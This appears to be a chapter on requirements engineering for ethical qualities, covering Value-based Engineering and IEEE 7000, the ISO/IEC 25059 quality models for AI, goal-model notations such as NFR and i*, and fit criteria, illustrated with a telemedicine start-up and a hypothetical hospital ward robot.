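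All three theories are Western, so the method requires a fourth question from the philosophy of the region where the system will run. The TM team asked only the first three. The totals also depend on who counts and how, and they don't measure how ethical the service was. In their 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler report that students of innovation management found 54 unique value violations and 63 positive values for a Viennese telemedicine start-up, apparently the same one.

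There are too many effects, 467, to design for each separately, so a specialist groups them. The 2020 article calls this person a value expert, and the standard has a similar role, the Value Lead. One participant worried that patients might lie about their condition on video to get a sick note, and asked whether the service encouraged a lack of accountability. The expert extracted the value the participant had named, accountability, and an unstated one, honesty. Other participants mentioned control over their health data, data security and anonymity, which the expert grouped under privacy.

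The grouping took several days and left 14 core values. In IEEE 7000, a core value is a value identified as central to a particular system in its context. A value quality is a way a core value may be expressed or undermined. For example, anonymity is a value quality of privacy. Many value qualities are quality goals in the sense used here, because a system can achieve them to different degrees. A service can keep its patients more or less anonymous, for instance.

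The TM team found its core values by counting which value names came up most often. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that frequent values can crowd out more essential ones, and tell the expert to trust their own judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders. That seems right, though it gives one person much influence over how the stakeholders' views are interpreted.

### Equality in the telemedicine service

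One of the 14 core values was equality. TM's chief executive held that every patient should be able to reach a good specialist, regardless of wealth or insurance. The team identified four value qualities for equality. The service should include poor and uninsured people (inclusion), and the recommended specialists had to be willing to treat the patients TM sent them (access). The other two qualities are ways equality could fail. The service could shut out people who had no computer or feared using one (exclusion), and biased information could lead TM's own doctors to take less care over a patient (loss of care).

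The team then ranked the core values. IEEE 7000 gives criteria for the ranking. For example, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, the organisation should not use people merely as a means, and its leaders should be able to take responsibility for the ranking under their own maxims. The organisation also has to consider existing ethical guidelines and outside expectations such as law, so privacy could be ranked above helpfulness again in the fashion shop.

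At TM, the researchers spread the 14 value clusters out on a table and moved them around with the chief executive. The researchers recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made TM a platform where doctors helped one another with difficult diagnoses. It would have stored and shared a lot of patient data, with privacy among its five most pressing concerns. The chief executive instead put equality first, followed by trustworthiness and accuracy. His ranking of the same values pointed to a lean help desk that passed patients on quickly and kept little data.

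Stakeholders rarely mention every quality of a core value, so the expert draws on law and philosophy to add the missing ones before writing requirements. TM's stakeholders, for instance, had not mentioned data portability, which European data-protection law includes under privacy. Each value quality then leads to one or more ethical value requirements. IEEE 7000 defines such a requirement as an "organizational or technical requirement" that serves values identified by stakeholders or through conceptual analysis. For informed consent, a requirement might be that the information is instantly accessible and comprehensible to laypeople. The team should add a minimum threshold where it can, so that someone can check the result later.

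The article derives five requirements from equality, none of them technical. TM had to find specialists who would treat poor patients at an affordable price, because a database of doctors who turn these patients away would not promote equality. Such requirements are hard to describe as qualities of a system unless "system" includes the organisation around the software, as it does for Spiekermann and Winkler.

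When management alone cannot meet a requirement, the team uses risk-based design. The team identifies threats, meaning anything that could realistically stop the requirement from being met, and designs a control against each one. Suppose TM required its doctors to take equal care over insured and uninsured patients. One threat is that a doctor sees the patient's insurance status and hurries the call. As a control, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest leaving that status off the doctor's screen.

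Most requirements get this fairly light treatment. For requirements that protect life or health, or are subject to strict laws, the team also judges how much damage a failure would do and chooses stronger controls to match the damage. Privacy at TM belonged in this group because European law treats health data as sensitive and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide income.

A value register records the whole chain under a numbering system, so an auditor can trace a control back to the value it serves. It also records who took part and where they disagreed, and includes the signatures of the executives who approved the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler mention Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided on the misleading emissions software. They also call the register objective proof of the engineers' intent to do good, but it is better evidence of who signed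 what, because a company could fill in an excellent register for a product that treats people badly.

TM did not get far enough to show what its requirements would achieve. The researchers presented their findings a year into the project, and the chief executive did not want to hear that rivalry and distrust among doctors could make his idea fail. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which finally declined to cooperate, and he gave up ranking doctors altogether. The stakeholders had warned that the service depended on the medical profession's support, so the analysis found a real problem. But the account comes from the people who designed the method, and it does not show whether the equality requirements would have helped uninsured patients.

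They conclude that the work should start early, before the business idea is fixed. Even then, the method is demanding. In a debriefing on a separate case, the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform estimated that the method would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again.

### Why the step down is open to dispute

A requirement does not follow from a value by calculation, though the numbers in a value register can make it look that way. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes how the two are connected in the values hierarchy of Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft. The hierarchy has general values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In one of his examples, housing for chickens, the value is animal welfare, a norm might be that hens need enough living space, and a requirement might set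 a minimum floor area per hen.

*Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements*, a 2023 summary of van de Poel's chapter, describes two relations between the levels. The first is that each item exists for the sake of the one above it. The farmer provides the floor area for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. The second relation, from higher levels to lower ones, is specification, which means making a general item more specific so that it can guide a design.

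IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, works through the value of autonomy. Two of its norms are to choose the option that supports users' autonomy and to refrain from steering their decisions. Its design requirements include always revealing the available options and showing the pros and cons of each. A similar hierarchy for the ward robot might run as follows:

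- Value: respect for the patient's choices.
- Norm: do not steer the patient's decision.
- Design requirement: when the robot offers a choice, it reads out every option in the same tone of voice.

Reading the hierarchy from the bottom up shows why each requirement is there. The robot keeps an even tone to avoid steering the patient, and it avoids steering her so that she can make her own choices. An engineer can also use the hierarchy to find requirements with nothing above them, which may be left over from an earlier project, and values that have had no effect on the design because nothing sits below them.

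The hierarchy is much less secure when read from the top down, from values to norms to requirements. According to IoF2020's guide, the relation between the layers "is not deductive", so a person can accept the value and reject the norm without contradiction. An experienced night nurse may agree that the robot should respect patients' choices and still think that a frightened patient at night needs a recommendation rather than a list of options read aloud evenly. Or she may accept the norm and object to the requirement, because patients tend to pick whichever option they heard last.

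Van de Poel sets two tests for a specification. Each norm has to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together have to be sufficient. The ward robot's hierarchy fails the second test as it stands, since a robot could read out its options in an even voice and then ignore the answer. Someone who disputes a specification can therefore argue that it fails one of these tests, and the designers have to reply with a reason.

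The value may be unclear as well. In slides published online by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which fits it to a context. Conceptualisation is philosophical work that needs little knowledge of hospitals, whereas specification needs people who know the ward. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, argue that designers often overlook conceptualisation, although different conceptions of a value lead to different requirements. For example, a social media platform built for deliberative democracy needs a different architecture from one built for direct democracy.

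The same happens with the patient on the floor who doesn't want the robot to fetch anyone. If respecting her choices means not interfering, the robot should leave her alone, but if it means helping her act on decisions she would stand by in the morning, the robot may first have to find out whether a sleeping pill has confused her. Both appear in the specification as "autonomy", so an engineer who doesn't ask which one the hospital means will choose one by accident.

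### Checking the list against the quality models

A team with its own list can compare it with the international quality models, which are standard sets of named software qualities. ISO/IEC 25010 covers product quality, the properties of the software or system itself. ISO/IEC 25019 covers quality in use, which concerns what happens when particular people use the product in a particular setting. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 has nine main characteristics, including reliability, security, safety and "interaction capability", the new name for usability. For the ward robot, product quality would include how reliably it detects a fall, and quality in use would include how patients experience a night with it.

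ISO/IEC (2023), in the standard ISO/IEC 25059, extends these models to AI systems, and offers its list as something against which a team can compare its requirements "for completeness". Four of its terms bear directly on ethics:

| Term | Meaning | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How far the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system | Product quality, and also quality in use |
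| User controllability | How far a user can intervene appropriately and in time | Product quality |
| Intervenability | How far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard | Product quality |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | How far the system reduces potential risk to society | Quality in use |

Distinguishing between user and operator is useful on the ward. A hospital will probably remember to give the nurse a stop button, which is a matter of intervenability. But a team that had thought only about accidents might have no requirement for user controllability, such as whether a patient can send the robot away from her bed.

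The comparison is much less useful for deciding what to remove from a project's list. Honesty and respect mattered a great deal at TM but have no heading of their own in the model. Their absence is no reason to remove them, since the standard covers AI systems in general and TM's stakeholders were talking about one service.

Societal and ethical risk mitigation is the broadest ethical heading and the least informative, because it covers so many topics. A note to its definition lists 11, including fairness, privacy, accountability, human control of technology, respect for the rule of law and labour practices. The software's installability, by contrast, has its own heading. A supplier could mark the ethical heading as covered after examining labour practices carefully but without considering privacy.

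*Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that the most prominent challenge was that existing quality models are weak. In individual studies, researchers object that ISO/IEC 25059 adds too few qualities specific to AI, lacks metrics and thresholds, and relies on a model of quality in use that neglects some stakeholders. ISO has a separate document on measurement, ISO/IEC TS 25058, which is also under revision.

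A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 reached the draft stage in December 2025, and national bodies voted on it until 12 March 2026. The draft aligns the model with the 2023 editions of ISO/IEC 25010 and 25019 and adds a third model, for AI services, according to its European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*. It also replaces the first edition's wording of risk "to society" with "potential societal or ethical risks". This change matters for ethics because the older wording left more room to argue that a robot that humiliates a single patient poses no risk to society.

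The draft also adds environmental sustainability to performance efficiency, defining it as a state in which the ecosystem and its functions are maintained for present and future generations. Like "patients feel respected", this describes the world outside the software. The draft's other new heading, environmental risk mitigation, doesn't have this problem because it refers to what the product does about the risk.

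After the vote closed, ISO still listed the revision as under development. By September 2026, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software quality website, listed it as a final draft, normally the last stage before publication. CEN has scheduled the European edition for July 2027. Until the revision is published, engineers can cite only the 2023 edition.

### Ethics as the reduction of risk

The standard places most ethical topics under risk mitigation, so the best ethical result a system can achieve is to do no harm. A ward robot that was switched off every night would create no ethical risks to mitigate. It would fail to detect falls, but the standard would not count this as an ethical failure.

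A list of risks has no obvious place for a system's benefits, yet 253 (54 per cent) of the 467 effects that TM's stakeholders described were positive. One was that shy patients could ask a doctor about delicate matters without meeting in person. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that lists of harms to avoid can make technology more humane but cannot show that a system is ethical in the sense of serving something good.

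Value-based Engineering also relies on risk, but defines it differently from ISO/IEC 25059, where the risk is harm to society. The team first names something worth having, and the risk is that the system will fail to provide it. "Uninsured patients never hear about the service" is a risk in this sense even if TM leaves them no worse off than before. Engineers can therefore use their familiar routine of threats and controls without reducing ethics to preventing harm.

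There is still a case for the standard's narrower heading of risk. If benefits and harms share a list, a supplier may be tempted to offset one against the other and report a surplus of 39 good effects, even though the people harmed may not be those who benefit. A separate heading keeps the harms visible, and some of them will be unacceptable whatever the benefit.

Risk assessment also involves value judgements, however. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that the way policies construct and calculate risks reproduces existing inequalities. She writes about government policy rather than quality models, but a hospital could make the same mistake by multiplying a harm's severity by its frequency across all patients. As with percentage targets, a harm that always falls on the same patient would barely affect the result.

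*Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) makes a narrower criticism, that the technical emphasis of ISO/IEC 25059 might overlook effects on society such as equity. The standard's note does mention fairness, but a team still has to work out what fairness requires of its system and who should judge whether the system achieves it.

### Whoever is invited decides

The most serious objection to finding ethical qualities by asking people is that the list depends on who is asked. If TM had consulted only its investors and its first hundred customers, it would probably have heard a lot about convenience and little about young doctors without ratings. The list also depends on the value expert who groups the remarks and the executive who decides which group comes first. At TM, the executive's decision went against the researchers' recommendation.

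Value-based Engineering has a philosophical reply. Spiekermann and Winkler follow the German philosopher Max Scheler in holding that values exist independently of anyone's opinion. Privacy, for example, would still have value even if a chief executive thought it outdated. On this view, stakeholders discover values rather than create them, so a badly chosen group produces an incomplete list that a better group could correct. Many philosophers would reject the premise. Even those who accept it have to decide whom to ask, and they have no independent list of the right values to check the answers against.

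The method's practical safeguards do not depend on Scheler. The team should invite critics of the system and organisations that speak for minorities, let everyone question claims on equal terms, and keep executives from imposing a ranking that the stakeholders do not support. It also has to collect feedback after launch, when people it overlooked may come forward. Spiekermann and Winkler admit that critics may be hard to attract and keep, and suggest that companies might have to pay them. Payment would help a small charity take part, but could also make it less willing to object.

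Critical systems heuristics, a method developed by the systems theorist Werner Ulrich, takes the objection as its starting point. Every plan draws a boundary around the people and facts that count, and no expert can draw it neutrally. Ulrich therefore asks planners to state their boundary and defend it. His 12 questions fall into four groups:

- Motivation: whose interests does the system serve, and what would count as an improvement?
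- Power: who controls the decisions and resources on which success depends?
- Knowledge: whose expertise counts, and what makes people trust it?
- Legitimacy: who speaks for those who are affected but have no part in the planning?

Planners answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. Suppose a hospital finds that its chief physician, the manufacturer and two recovered patients chose the ward robot's values. For the legitimacy question, planners then ask who spoke for patients with dementia, who are perhaps the most likely to meet the robot at night and the least likely to attend a workshop. If nobody did, and the hospital thinks somebody should have, it has found a specific fault it can correct, for example by inviting relatives or an independent advocate.

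This does not remove the power to decide who counts, since somebody still has to answer the "ought" questions. A determined manager could answer them all to suit himself, but he would have to do so in writing, where a nurse or a patients' group could challenge him. The choice of participants still shapes the list, but the people left out should at least be able to see how.

*Towards Ethics-Driven Requirements Engineering* proposes adding Ulrich's questions to Guizzardi and colleagues' framework for automated vehicles, to help engineers identify a wider range of stakeholders and make the boundaries of the analysis explicit. So far this is a preliminary research design that applies both methods retrospectively to a realistic vehicle project. Such a study can reveal whom the original engineers overlooked, but a project could only learn whether those people would have changed the car by involving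 them before the design was settled.

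## Drawing ethical qualities in a goal model

The ward robot's designers can learn from a value register that patients want privacy and quick help after a fall. The register doesn't help them choose between a camera and a wristband, since each device is better for one of these values. To compare designs, engineers draw a goal model, a diagram that links general goals to more specific ones and to the design choices that help or hinder them. Several current notations descend from the NFR (non-functional requirement) Framework, which grew out of the Toronto group's work in the early 1990s.

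### Clouds, links and labels

*The NFR Framework in Action* (Chung, Nixon, Yu and Mylopoulos, 2000) teaches the notation with a system for managing credit card accounts. The notation shows each quality goal as a cloud with a type and a topic. The type is the quality, such as security, and the topic is whatever should have it, such as customer accounts. Engineers often put the topic in brackets, so the ward robot might have the goal "Privacy [bedside check]".

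"Security" means different things to different people, so the engineer refines it into narrower goals. She can split the type (security) into integrity, confidentiality and availability, or split the topic (accounts) into, for example, gold accounts and regular accounts. She joins the lines from the narrower goals with an arc that means AND if the broad goal needs all of them, or a different arc that means OR if any one is enough.

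Splitting an ethical quality by topic often reveals more than splitting it by type. Splitting the type "privacy" gives questions such as how much the robot sees and how long the hospital keeps the pictures. Splitting its topic gives the privacy of patients who are asleep, of patients with dementia, and of visitors. If the engineer thinks to draw a separate cloud for patients with dementia under an AND, protecting other people's privacy cannot make up for failing to protect theirs, whereas it could under a percentage target for the whole ward.

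The engineer keeps refining a goal until it becomes something that people can build. A programmer can't program "fast response" directly but can add an index to a database. The index is an operationalisation, drawn as a cloud with a thick outline. Operationalisations can have parts and alternatives too. For example, restricting access to account data requires identifying users, authenticating them and checking their eligibility, and the system could authenticate them by PIN, by signature or by asking for additional identification.

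Contribution links connect the design choices to the quality goals they affect. The commonest version has four strengths, which Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016), in *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*, define in terms of evidence:

| Link | Meaning | Label the goal receives if the designers adopt the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Enough evidence that the goal is satisfied | Satisfied |
| Help | Weak evidence that the goal is satisfied | Weakly satisfied |
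| Hurt | Weak evidence that the goal is not satisfied | Weakly denied |
| Break | Enough evidence that the goal is not satisfied | Denied |

One choice may affect several goals. Storing account data uncompressed speeds up the response but takes more space. The Toronto group keeps catalogues of such side effects, and engineers who check a diagram against them can find goals they left out. In the credit card example, the engineer considers asking for additional identification and adds user-friendliness to the diagram because the request would harm it. A similar catalogue for ethics might help a hospital notice that a camera meant for patients also films their visitors. The sample catalogue of goal types in *The NFR Framework in Action* includes confidentiality but not fairness or respect, so the robot's designers would have to write many of the entries themselves.

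The engineer can also record her reasons as claims, which are drawn as dashed clouds. In the example, checking every user's eligibility slows the system down, and the developer accepts this with the claim "Optimized validation will not hurt response time much." The claim stays in the diagram, so a colleague can later ask whether it was true.

Once the developer has accepted some design choices and rejected others, she works out labels from the bottom of the diagram to the top. A positive link passes a good label upwards, and a negative link turns it into a bad one. If several links give a goal conflicting labels, the developer decides which to use. In the example, two choices favour response time and one counts against it, and the developer labels it satisfied on the basis of her claim about optimised validation. At the end, accuracy, confidentiality, response time and user-friendliness are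 satisfied and storage space is denied. Security, one of the two goals she started from, still has no label because parts of it need more work.

The developer may override any label at any time, which is reasonable for quality goals but would be dangerous for limits. If the designers drew "never send images outside the hospital" as another cloud, a developer could accept a cross beside it in exchange for ticks elsewhere. The designers should instead discard any design that breaks the limit before they compare the rest.

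### Three designs for the ward robot

Suppose the hospital's main quality goal is "respectful night care", and the designers refine it with an AND into privacy and timely help. They have three designs, none of which sends images outside the building:

- Design A streams camera images to a server on the ward, where powerful software looks for falls. It hurts privacy and makes timely help.
- Design B processes the images on board the robot and sends out only an alarm. It helps privacy, although there is still a camera, and it helps timely help, although the smaller processor will miss some falls.
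- Design C has no camera and detects falls with a wristband. It makes privacy and hurts timely help, because some patients take the band off at night.

Each link gives a label to privacy or to timely help, as in the table of links above. The designers then need a rule for the AND. Horkoff and Yu (2009), in *Evaluating Goal Achievement in Enterprise Modeling*, give the upper goal the lowest label found among the goals it needs. The result is as follows:

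| Design | Privacy | Timely help | Respectful night care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: images to a ward server | Weakly denied | Satisfied | Weakly denied |
| B: images stay on the robot | Weakly satisfied | Weakly satisfied | Weakly satisfied |
| C: wristband, no camera | Satisfied | Weakly denied | Weakly denied |

Design B ranks highest because the hospital stated that respectful care needs both privacy and timely help, even though B is not the best design for either one. Design A's excellent fall detection cannot compensate for the loss of privacy from its cameras.

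If the hospital cannot afford design B, the labels do not help it choose between A and C. Both leave the top goal weakly denied, and that label covers a wide range. A server hurts privacy whether it keeps blurred outlines for ten seconds or sharp video for a month. The wristband might delay help by 20 seconds or by 20 minutes. The labels rank the designs but do not measure the distance between them, so the designers also cannot say how much better B is than the others.

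Designs with the same top label can also differ on the lower goals. A fourth design that hurt both privacy and timely help would be weakly denied, like A and C, although each of those is better than it on one goal and no worse on the other. The designers should therefore compare the labels on the lower goals as well as the top one.

Van Lamsweerde found a similar tie in his meeting scheduler example. The scheduler could find out when people are free by emailing them or by reading their electronic diaries. Email gives more accurate answers, so fewer meetings have to be rearranged, but it is slower and bothers people. When he propagated the labels, both options were "undetermined" at the top, though the diary option had a denied goal just below it, which counts somewhat against it. He concludes that labels quickly become inconclusive further up the diagram. He also objects that every goal at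 the bottom counts equally, even though knowing people's real availability matters much more than sparing them a message. His remedy is to weight the goals and score the options numerically.

His propagation rules were coarser than the ones used here for the robot, and no single set of rules is standard. Supakkul's *Label Propagation* documents a software tool that lets the user choose between a closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the diagram as false, and an open-world assumption, which treats it as unknown. Switching makes the tool recalculate every label, so two teams could draw the same diagram, make the same choices and report different results. A hospital that receives labels from a supplier should ask which rules produced them.

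### Adding the people

The robot's diagram has clouds for privacy and timely help but nothing for the patient or the nurse. Eric Yu, one of the Toronto researchers, added people in a notation called i*, short for "distributed intentionality". According to *Analyzing Goal Models*, i* kept the clouds, the AND and OR links and the contribution links of the NFR Framework. It added tasks, resources, goals with a definite test of success, and actors who depend on one another. The Tropos method, which Detweiler's team tested on a conference management system, adopted these models.

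Yu, in *Agent-Oriented Modelling*, illustrates the dependencies with a patient whom a healthcare provider monitors at home. There are four kinds:

- Goal: the patient depends on the provider to treat her sickness, and the provider chooses how.
- Task: the provider depends on the patient to follow a treatment plan, which prescribes what she should do.
- Resource: the provider depends on the patient for her vital signs.
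- Quality goal: the patient depends on the provider for a treatment plan that is flexible enough to fit into her life.

A person who depends on someone else can achieve something she could not achieve alone, but she becomes vulnerable if the other party fails. For quality goals, Yu adds that the person who depends on the quality decides whether it is good enough, while the other party proposes ways to achieve it. This rule matters a great deal for ethics. For example, the patient judges whether the plan is flexible, and the provider offers her alternatives.

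On the ward, the patient depends on the robot for privacy, and the night nurse depends on it for a prompt alarm. Under Yu's rule, the manufacturer can propose on-board processing or a wristband, but the patient decides whether either is private enough. The notation does not ensure that anyone consults her, so a hospital could draw the arrow correctly and still fill in the label on her behalf.

Choosing between kinds of dependency is also an ethical judgement. Yu treats the vital signs as a resource because he sees no problem in obtaining them, and in his notation there are no open questions about a resource. A patient who dislikes sending her heart rate to a company's computer would disagree, and would want at least a quality goal beside the resource, such as "collect no more than the treatment needs".

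By 2016 researchers had modified i* in so many ways that newcomers found it hard to learn. The guide to iStar 2.0 sets out a common core and replaces the word "softgoal" with "quality". Dalpiaz and colleagues define a quality as an attribute for which an actor wants "some level of achievement", and the analyst may state that level exactly or leave it vague. The new word also covers qualities with a clear-cut test, such as van Lamsweerde's confidentiality goal. A dotted line connects a quality to the goal, task or resource it describes, serving much the same purpose as a topic in the older notation.

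In iStar 2.0, an analyst can also draw a contribution link from one quality to another. She could use one to state directly that transparency about reviewers' names hurts their privacy, which Detweiler's team could not do in Tropos.

However, iStar 2.0 allows AND refinement only for goals and tasks. The robot's designers would have to connect privacy and timely help to respectful night care with contribution links, such as two help links, and the calculation would no longer be automatic. Design A would give the top goal one piece of evidence against and one in favour. Horkoff and Yu leave it to people to weigh such mixed evidence and to decide whether two weak pieces of evidence in favour, as in design B, add up to full satisfaction. The designers would have to judge all three designs themselves.

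That is less convenient, but it shows that when the designers drew the AND, they had already decided that a faster rescue could never make up for a loss of privacy. A patient who has lain on the floor for an hour with a broken hip might gladly give up some privacy to be rescued sooner.

A non-profit organisation that counselled young people by telephone wanted to reach more of them over the internet. Horkoff and Yu used a simplified model to examine what would happen if it opened an online chat room. For the young people, the chat room offered quick and comfortable help but endangered their anonymity, so "get effective help" was only weakly satisfied. The counsellors would reach more people but do worse work and tire sooner, and the analysts judged that the counsellors would be mostly unhappy. The organisation risked a scandal and a loss of funds. Horkoff and Yu rejected the chat room. Each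 actor had separate labels, so a reader can see whom it would have harmed.

The full study had 63 actors and 405 possible dependencies. The organisation received the analysis well and then kept a modified version of its existing bulletin board, partly because it lacked the staff to handle more online traffic.

### Goals about how people feel

"Patients feel respected" failed the earlier test for a quality of the software because it describes the patients. Leon Sterling and Kuldar Taveter's style of agent-oriented modelling now has a place for such statements. *Identifying human values from goal models* (Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of goal in this style. "Do" goals are what the system should achieve, "be" goals are the qualities it should have, and "feel" goals are how people should feel when they use it. Sterling and Taveter at first drew feelings as quality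 goals. Later researchers gave feelings their own symbol, the emotional goal, and developed it in work on emergency alarms for older people.

The functional goals form a tree with the system's purpose at the top. The analyst attaches each quality goal to the functional goal it describes, and the quality goal also applies to everything below that functional goal. She also attaches roles, such as patient or nurse, and connects each emotional goal to the role that should have the feeling. In a model of the ward robot, "unobtrusive" might be a quality goal attached to "check on patients". The same functional goal might have the emotional goals "left in peace" for the patient, "informed" for the night nurse and "reassured" for the daughter at home.

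People without technical training can read such a tree fairly easily, which makes it useful in a workshop. It is less useful for choosing between designs, because it has no links to show that a design helps one goal and hurts another.

Iqbal and colleagues examined whether emotional goals could reveal the values behind a set of requirements. They studied Pharaon, a European project with 40 partners that develops technology to help older people stay healthy and independent. They randomly picked three of its six trial sites, in Italy, the Netherlands and Slovenia, and used six goal models already drawn for the project. They took their list of values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which has ten categories, including security, self-direction, benevolence and tradition.

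Five of the paper's authors did the analysis. After a trial on a model from another site and a joint practice session, each worked alone to assign values to every emotional goal in all six models, considering the goal's role and function. They then met to settle their differences, and one of them, a social scientist, moderated.

The models contained 46 emotional goals, 23 of them distinct. The analysts found values in them 79 times, covering all ten categories except tradition. Security came up 20 times and self-direction 15 times, together making up 44 per cent of the total.

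The same feeling often pointed to different values. The analysts thought that an older person who wants to feel informed about her health is seeking independence and security, while a relative who wants to feel informed about her is seeking to be helpful and to have some power over her care. An engineer who wrote only "users should feel informed" would miss a possible conflict, since the older person may not want her relative to know everything.

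In Schwartz's theory, security includes health and a sense of belonging, which were the two most frequent items in the whole study, so the figure for security does not show that older people mainly wanted protection from accidents or data theft. Universalism, the category that contains equality and social justice, appeared only twice, although the paper's discussion section states that it did not appear at all. The low count may reflect the project's subject. It may also reflect the method, because an emotional goal describes how one role should feel, and unfair treatment is often visible only when somebody compares two people.

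The study shows that five trained analysts can agree on values after discussion, but it gives no figure for how often they agreed beforehand. The researchers had not yet asked any older people whether the values were right. They also left out the models' quality goals, which they plan to include later. The study did not test whether naming the values changed anything in the technology.

### Whose opinion a link records

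An analyst decided that design A "hurts" privacy rather than "breaks" it, but the notation has no rule for making that choice. The calculation that follows can make the analyst's guess look like a finding. Van Lamsweerde objects that labels and link strengths do not correspond to anything observable in the system. He accepts them as a quick, low-effort first estimate but doubts that they can support a serious decision.

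In the robot example, the comparison between designs depends heavily on one guess. The designers drew a "help" link from design B to privacy because the images never leave the robot. But a patient who wakes to find a camera above her bed may not know or care where the images go. If the link should therefore be "hurt", design B becomes weakly denied, and all three designs tie. Other links matter much less. The wristband records whenever a patient gets up, so one could argue that design C only helps privacy, but its top label would stay the same because timely help is already weakly denied. Designers can find the links that matter by changing them one at a time.

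Defenders of goal models can reply that a designer who picks the camera without drawing a model has also judged its effect on privacy, but nobody else can see that judgement. Once she has drawn a link marked "help", a nurse can disagree with it. The reply is good but incomplete, because the nurse also needs to know why the designer chose "help".

*RationalGRL* addresses this gap for GRL, a goal notation based on i* and the NFR Framework. A finished GRL model shows that a choice contributes negatively to a goal but not why. Analysts can record beliefs in GRL but cannot attach them to links, whereas the older NFR Framework lets them attach claims to links. To see how people argue about goals, *RationalGRL* analysed more than four hours of recorded discussions in which students designed a traffic simulator. It found 222 instances of arguments and critical questions, such as whether an action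 has a negative side effect.

RationalGRL stores these arguments with the model and determines which of them to accept. An argument is accepted if every argument that attacks it is rejected. On the ward, the designer argues that on-board processing helps privacy, and the nurse objects that patients still feel watched. If the designer answers that a visible shutter covers the lens between checks, and nobody attacks that answer, the nurse's objection is rejected and the link is kept. If a patient then points out that the shutter is open during the checks, which is when she feels watched, the designer's answer is rejected and the nurse's objection is accepted again. The method keeps track of the dispute, but it cannot establish whether patients feel watched.

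When discussion doesn't settle a disagreement, analysts can draw more than one model. Horkoff and Yu describe a study of Trusted Computing, a computer security technology. Its supporters said it would protect users, while its opponents said it would make them less secure and restrict what they could do with their own machines. The analysts modelled both views and compared the consequences. In an early round, the opponents' model implied that nobody would buy the technology. This seemed implausible, so the modeller went back to the sources and added reasons why people might buy it anyway, such as being locked in to a product. A hospital could likewise draw one model with the nurses' links and another with the patients', then check whether the same design does best in both.

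A little evidence suggests that working through the labels makes people revise their views. Horkoff and Yu asked five people to answer questions about three goal models, first without the procedure and then with it. On the second attempt they made 40 changes to their answers and 40 further changes to the models, and took an average of 11.1 minutes per question instead of 9.5. All five said they understood the subject better. But they had taken part in the study that produced the models, and one of them was an author of the paper. They also always used the procedure second, so some of the changes may have come from looking again, and they had already made 71 changes to the models before they used it.

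The size of a goal model is a more practical obstacle to open dispute. The largest model in Horkoff and Yu's work with the counselling organisation had 544 elements, and they concede that stakeholders can't easily understand such large models or their complicated results. In the project's first phase, they presented small excerpts in reports and slides instead. For the ward robot, an excerpt with one design, two goals and the reason for each link would fit on a sheet of paper that a nurse could go through with a patient, though the designers would still choose the excerpt.

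## Measuring an ethical quality

A label such as "weakly satisfied" in a goal model does not correspond to anything observable on a hospital ward, but the hospital needs a measurement to decide whether to accept the manufacturer's robot. Engineers write the acceptance test as a fit criterion, which specifies the measure, threshold and context that determine when a requirement is met. Lu and colleagues advise engineers to make ethical requirements measurable where sensible and to avoid unverifiable ones.

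The literature gives engineers less help with this than they might expect. In *An Investigation into the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements*, Mairiza, Zowghi and Nurmuliani reviewed 182 publications and listed 252 types of non-functional requirement, 114 of which were qualities. They found neither a definition nor any attributes for 61 of the qualities (53.5 per cent), only a definition for 30, and both for 23. They use "attribute" to mean a component of a quality, as confidentiality is a component of security, and not a metric, so some of the 23 may also lack a usable measure. Privacy and safety are among the 23, while accountability, anonymity and auditability are among the 61. Fairness, transparency and explainability are not on the list, which is less surprising for a survey from 2010 than it would be today.

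### From a goal to a fit criterion

Suppose a patient in bed tells the ward robot to go away. The hospital's goal is "the robot respects a patient's refusal", and to turn it into a fit criterion an engineer has to choose five things:

- An observable stand-in: nobody can see respect, but anybody can see whether the robot leaves.
- A scale: the seconds between the end of the refusal and the moment the robot is two metres from the bed.
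- A threshold: 5 seconds, in at least 99 per cent of refusals.
- A population: every refusal by every patient on the ward, including whispers and a wave of the hand.
- A context: at night, with ordinary ward noise, when the robot has not detected a fall.

The robot must leave within 5 seconds in at least 99 per cent of refusals. Each of these choices is open to dispute. The context does not cover a patient on the floor who wants nobody fetched, so the hospital needs to decide her case separately. Five seconds may feel very long to someone with a machine leaning over her, so the engineer could test several delays with patients before choosing one.

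The population is the easiest choice to get wrong. If it includes only the refusals that the robot's software recognises, a robot that misses almost every refusal could still score 100 per cent. Somebody has to identify the refusals independently of the robot. Two nurses could watch the trials separately, and if they often disagreed, the engineer would have to define "refusal" more clearly before measuring anything.

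### Partial satisfaction

The wording "at least 99 per cent" allows for the robot sometimes failing. *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, by Letier and van Lamsweerde, gives a general method for goals of this kind. Its main example is the London Ambulance Service, whose goal is for an ambulance to reach every urgent incident within 14 minutes. The method keeps the goal unchanged and attaches two things to it.

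One is a quality variable, a quantity that varies from case to case over a stated set of cases. Here it is the response time, and the cases are all reported incidents. The other is an objective function, a quantity to maximise or minimise, usually with a target:

P(response time ≤ 14 minutes): target 95%, currently 80%

P(response time ≤ 8 minutes): target 50%, currently 35%

Both targets came from government standards. Having both matters because a service that let everyone wait 13 minutes would fully meet the 14-minute target. The robot's requirement can be written in the same form: the quality variable is its leaving time, the cases are all refusals on the ward, and the objective is P(leaving time ≤ 5 seconds) with a target of 99 per cent.

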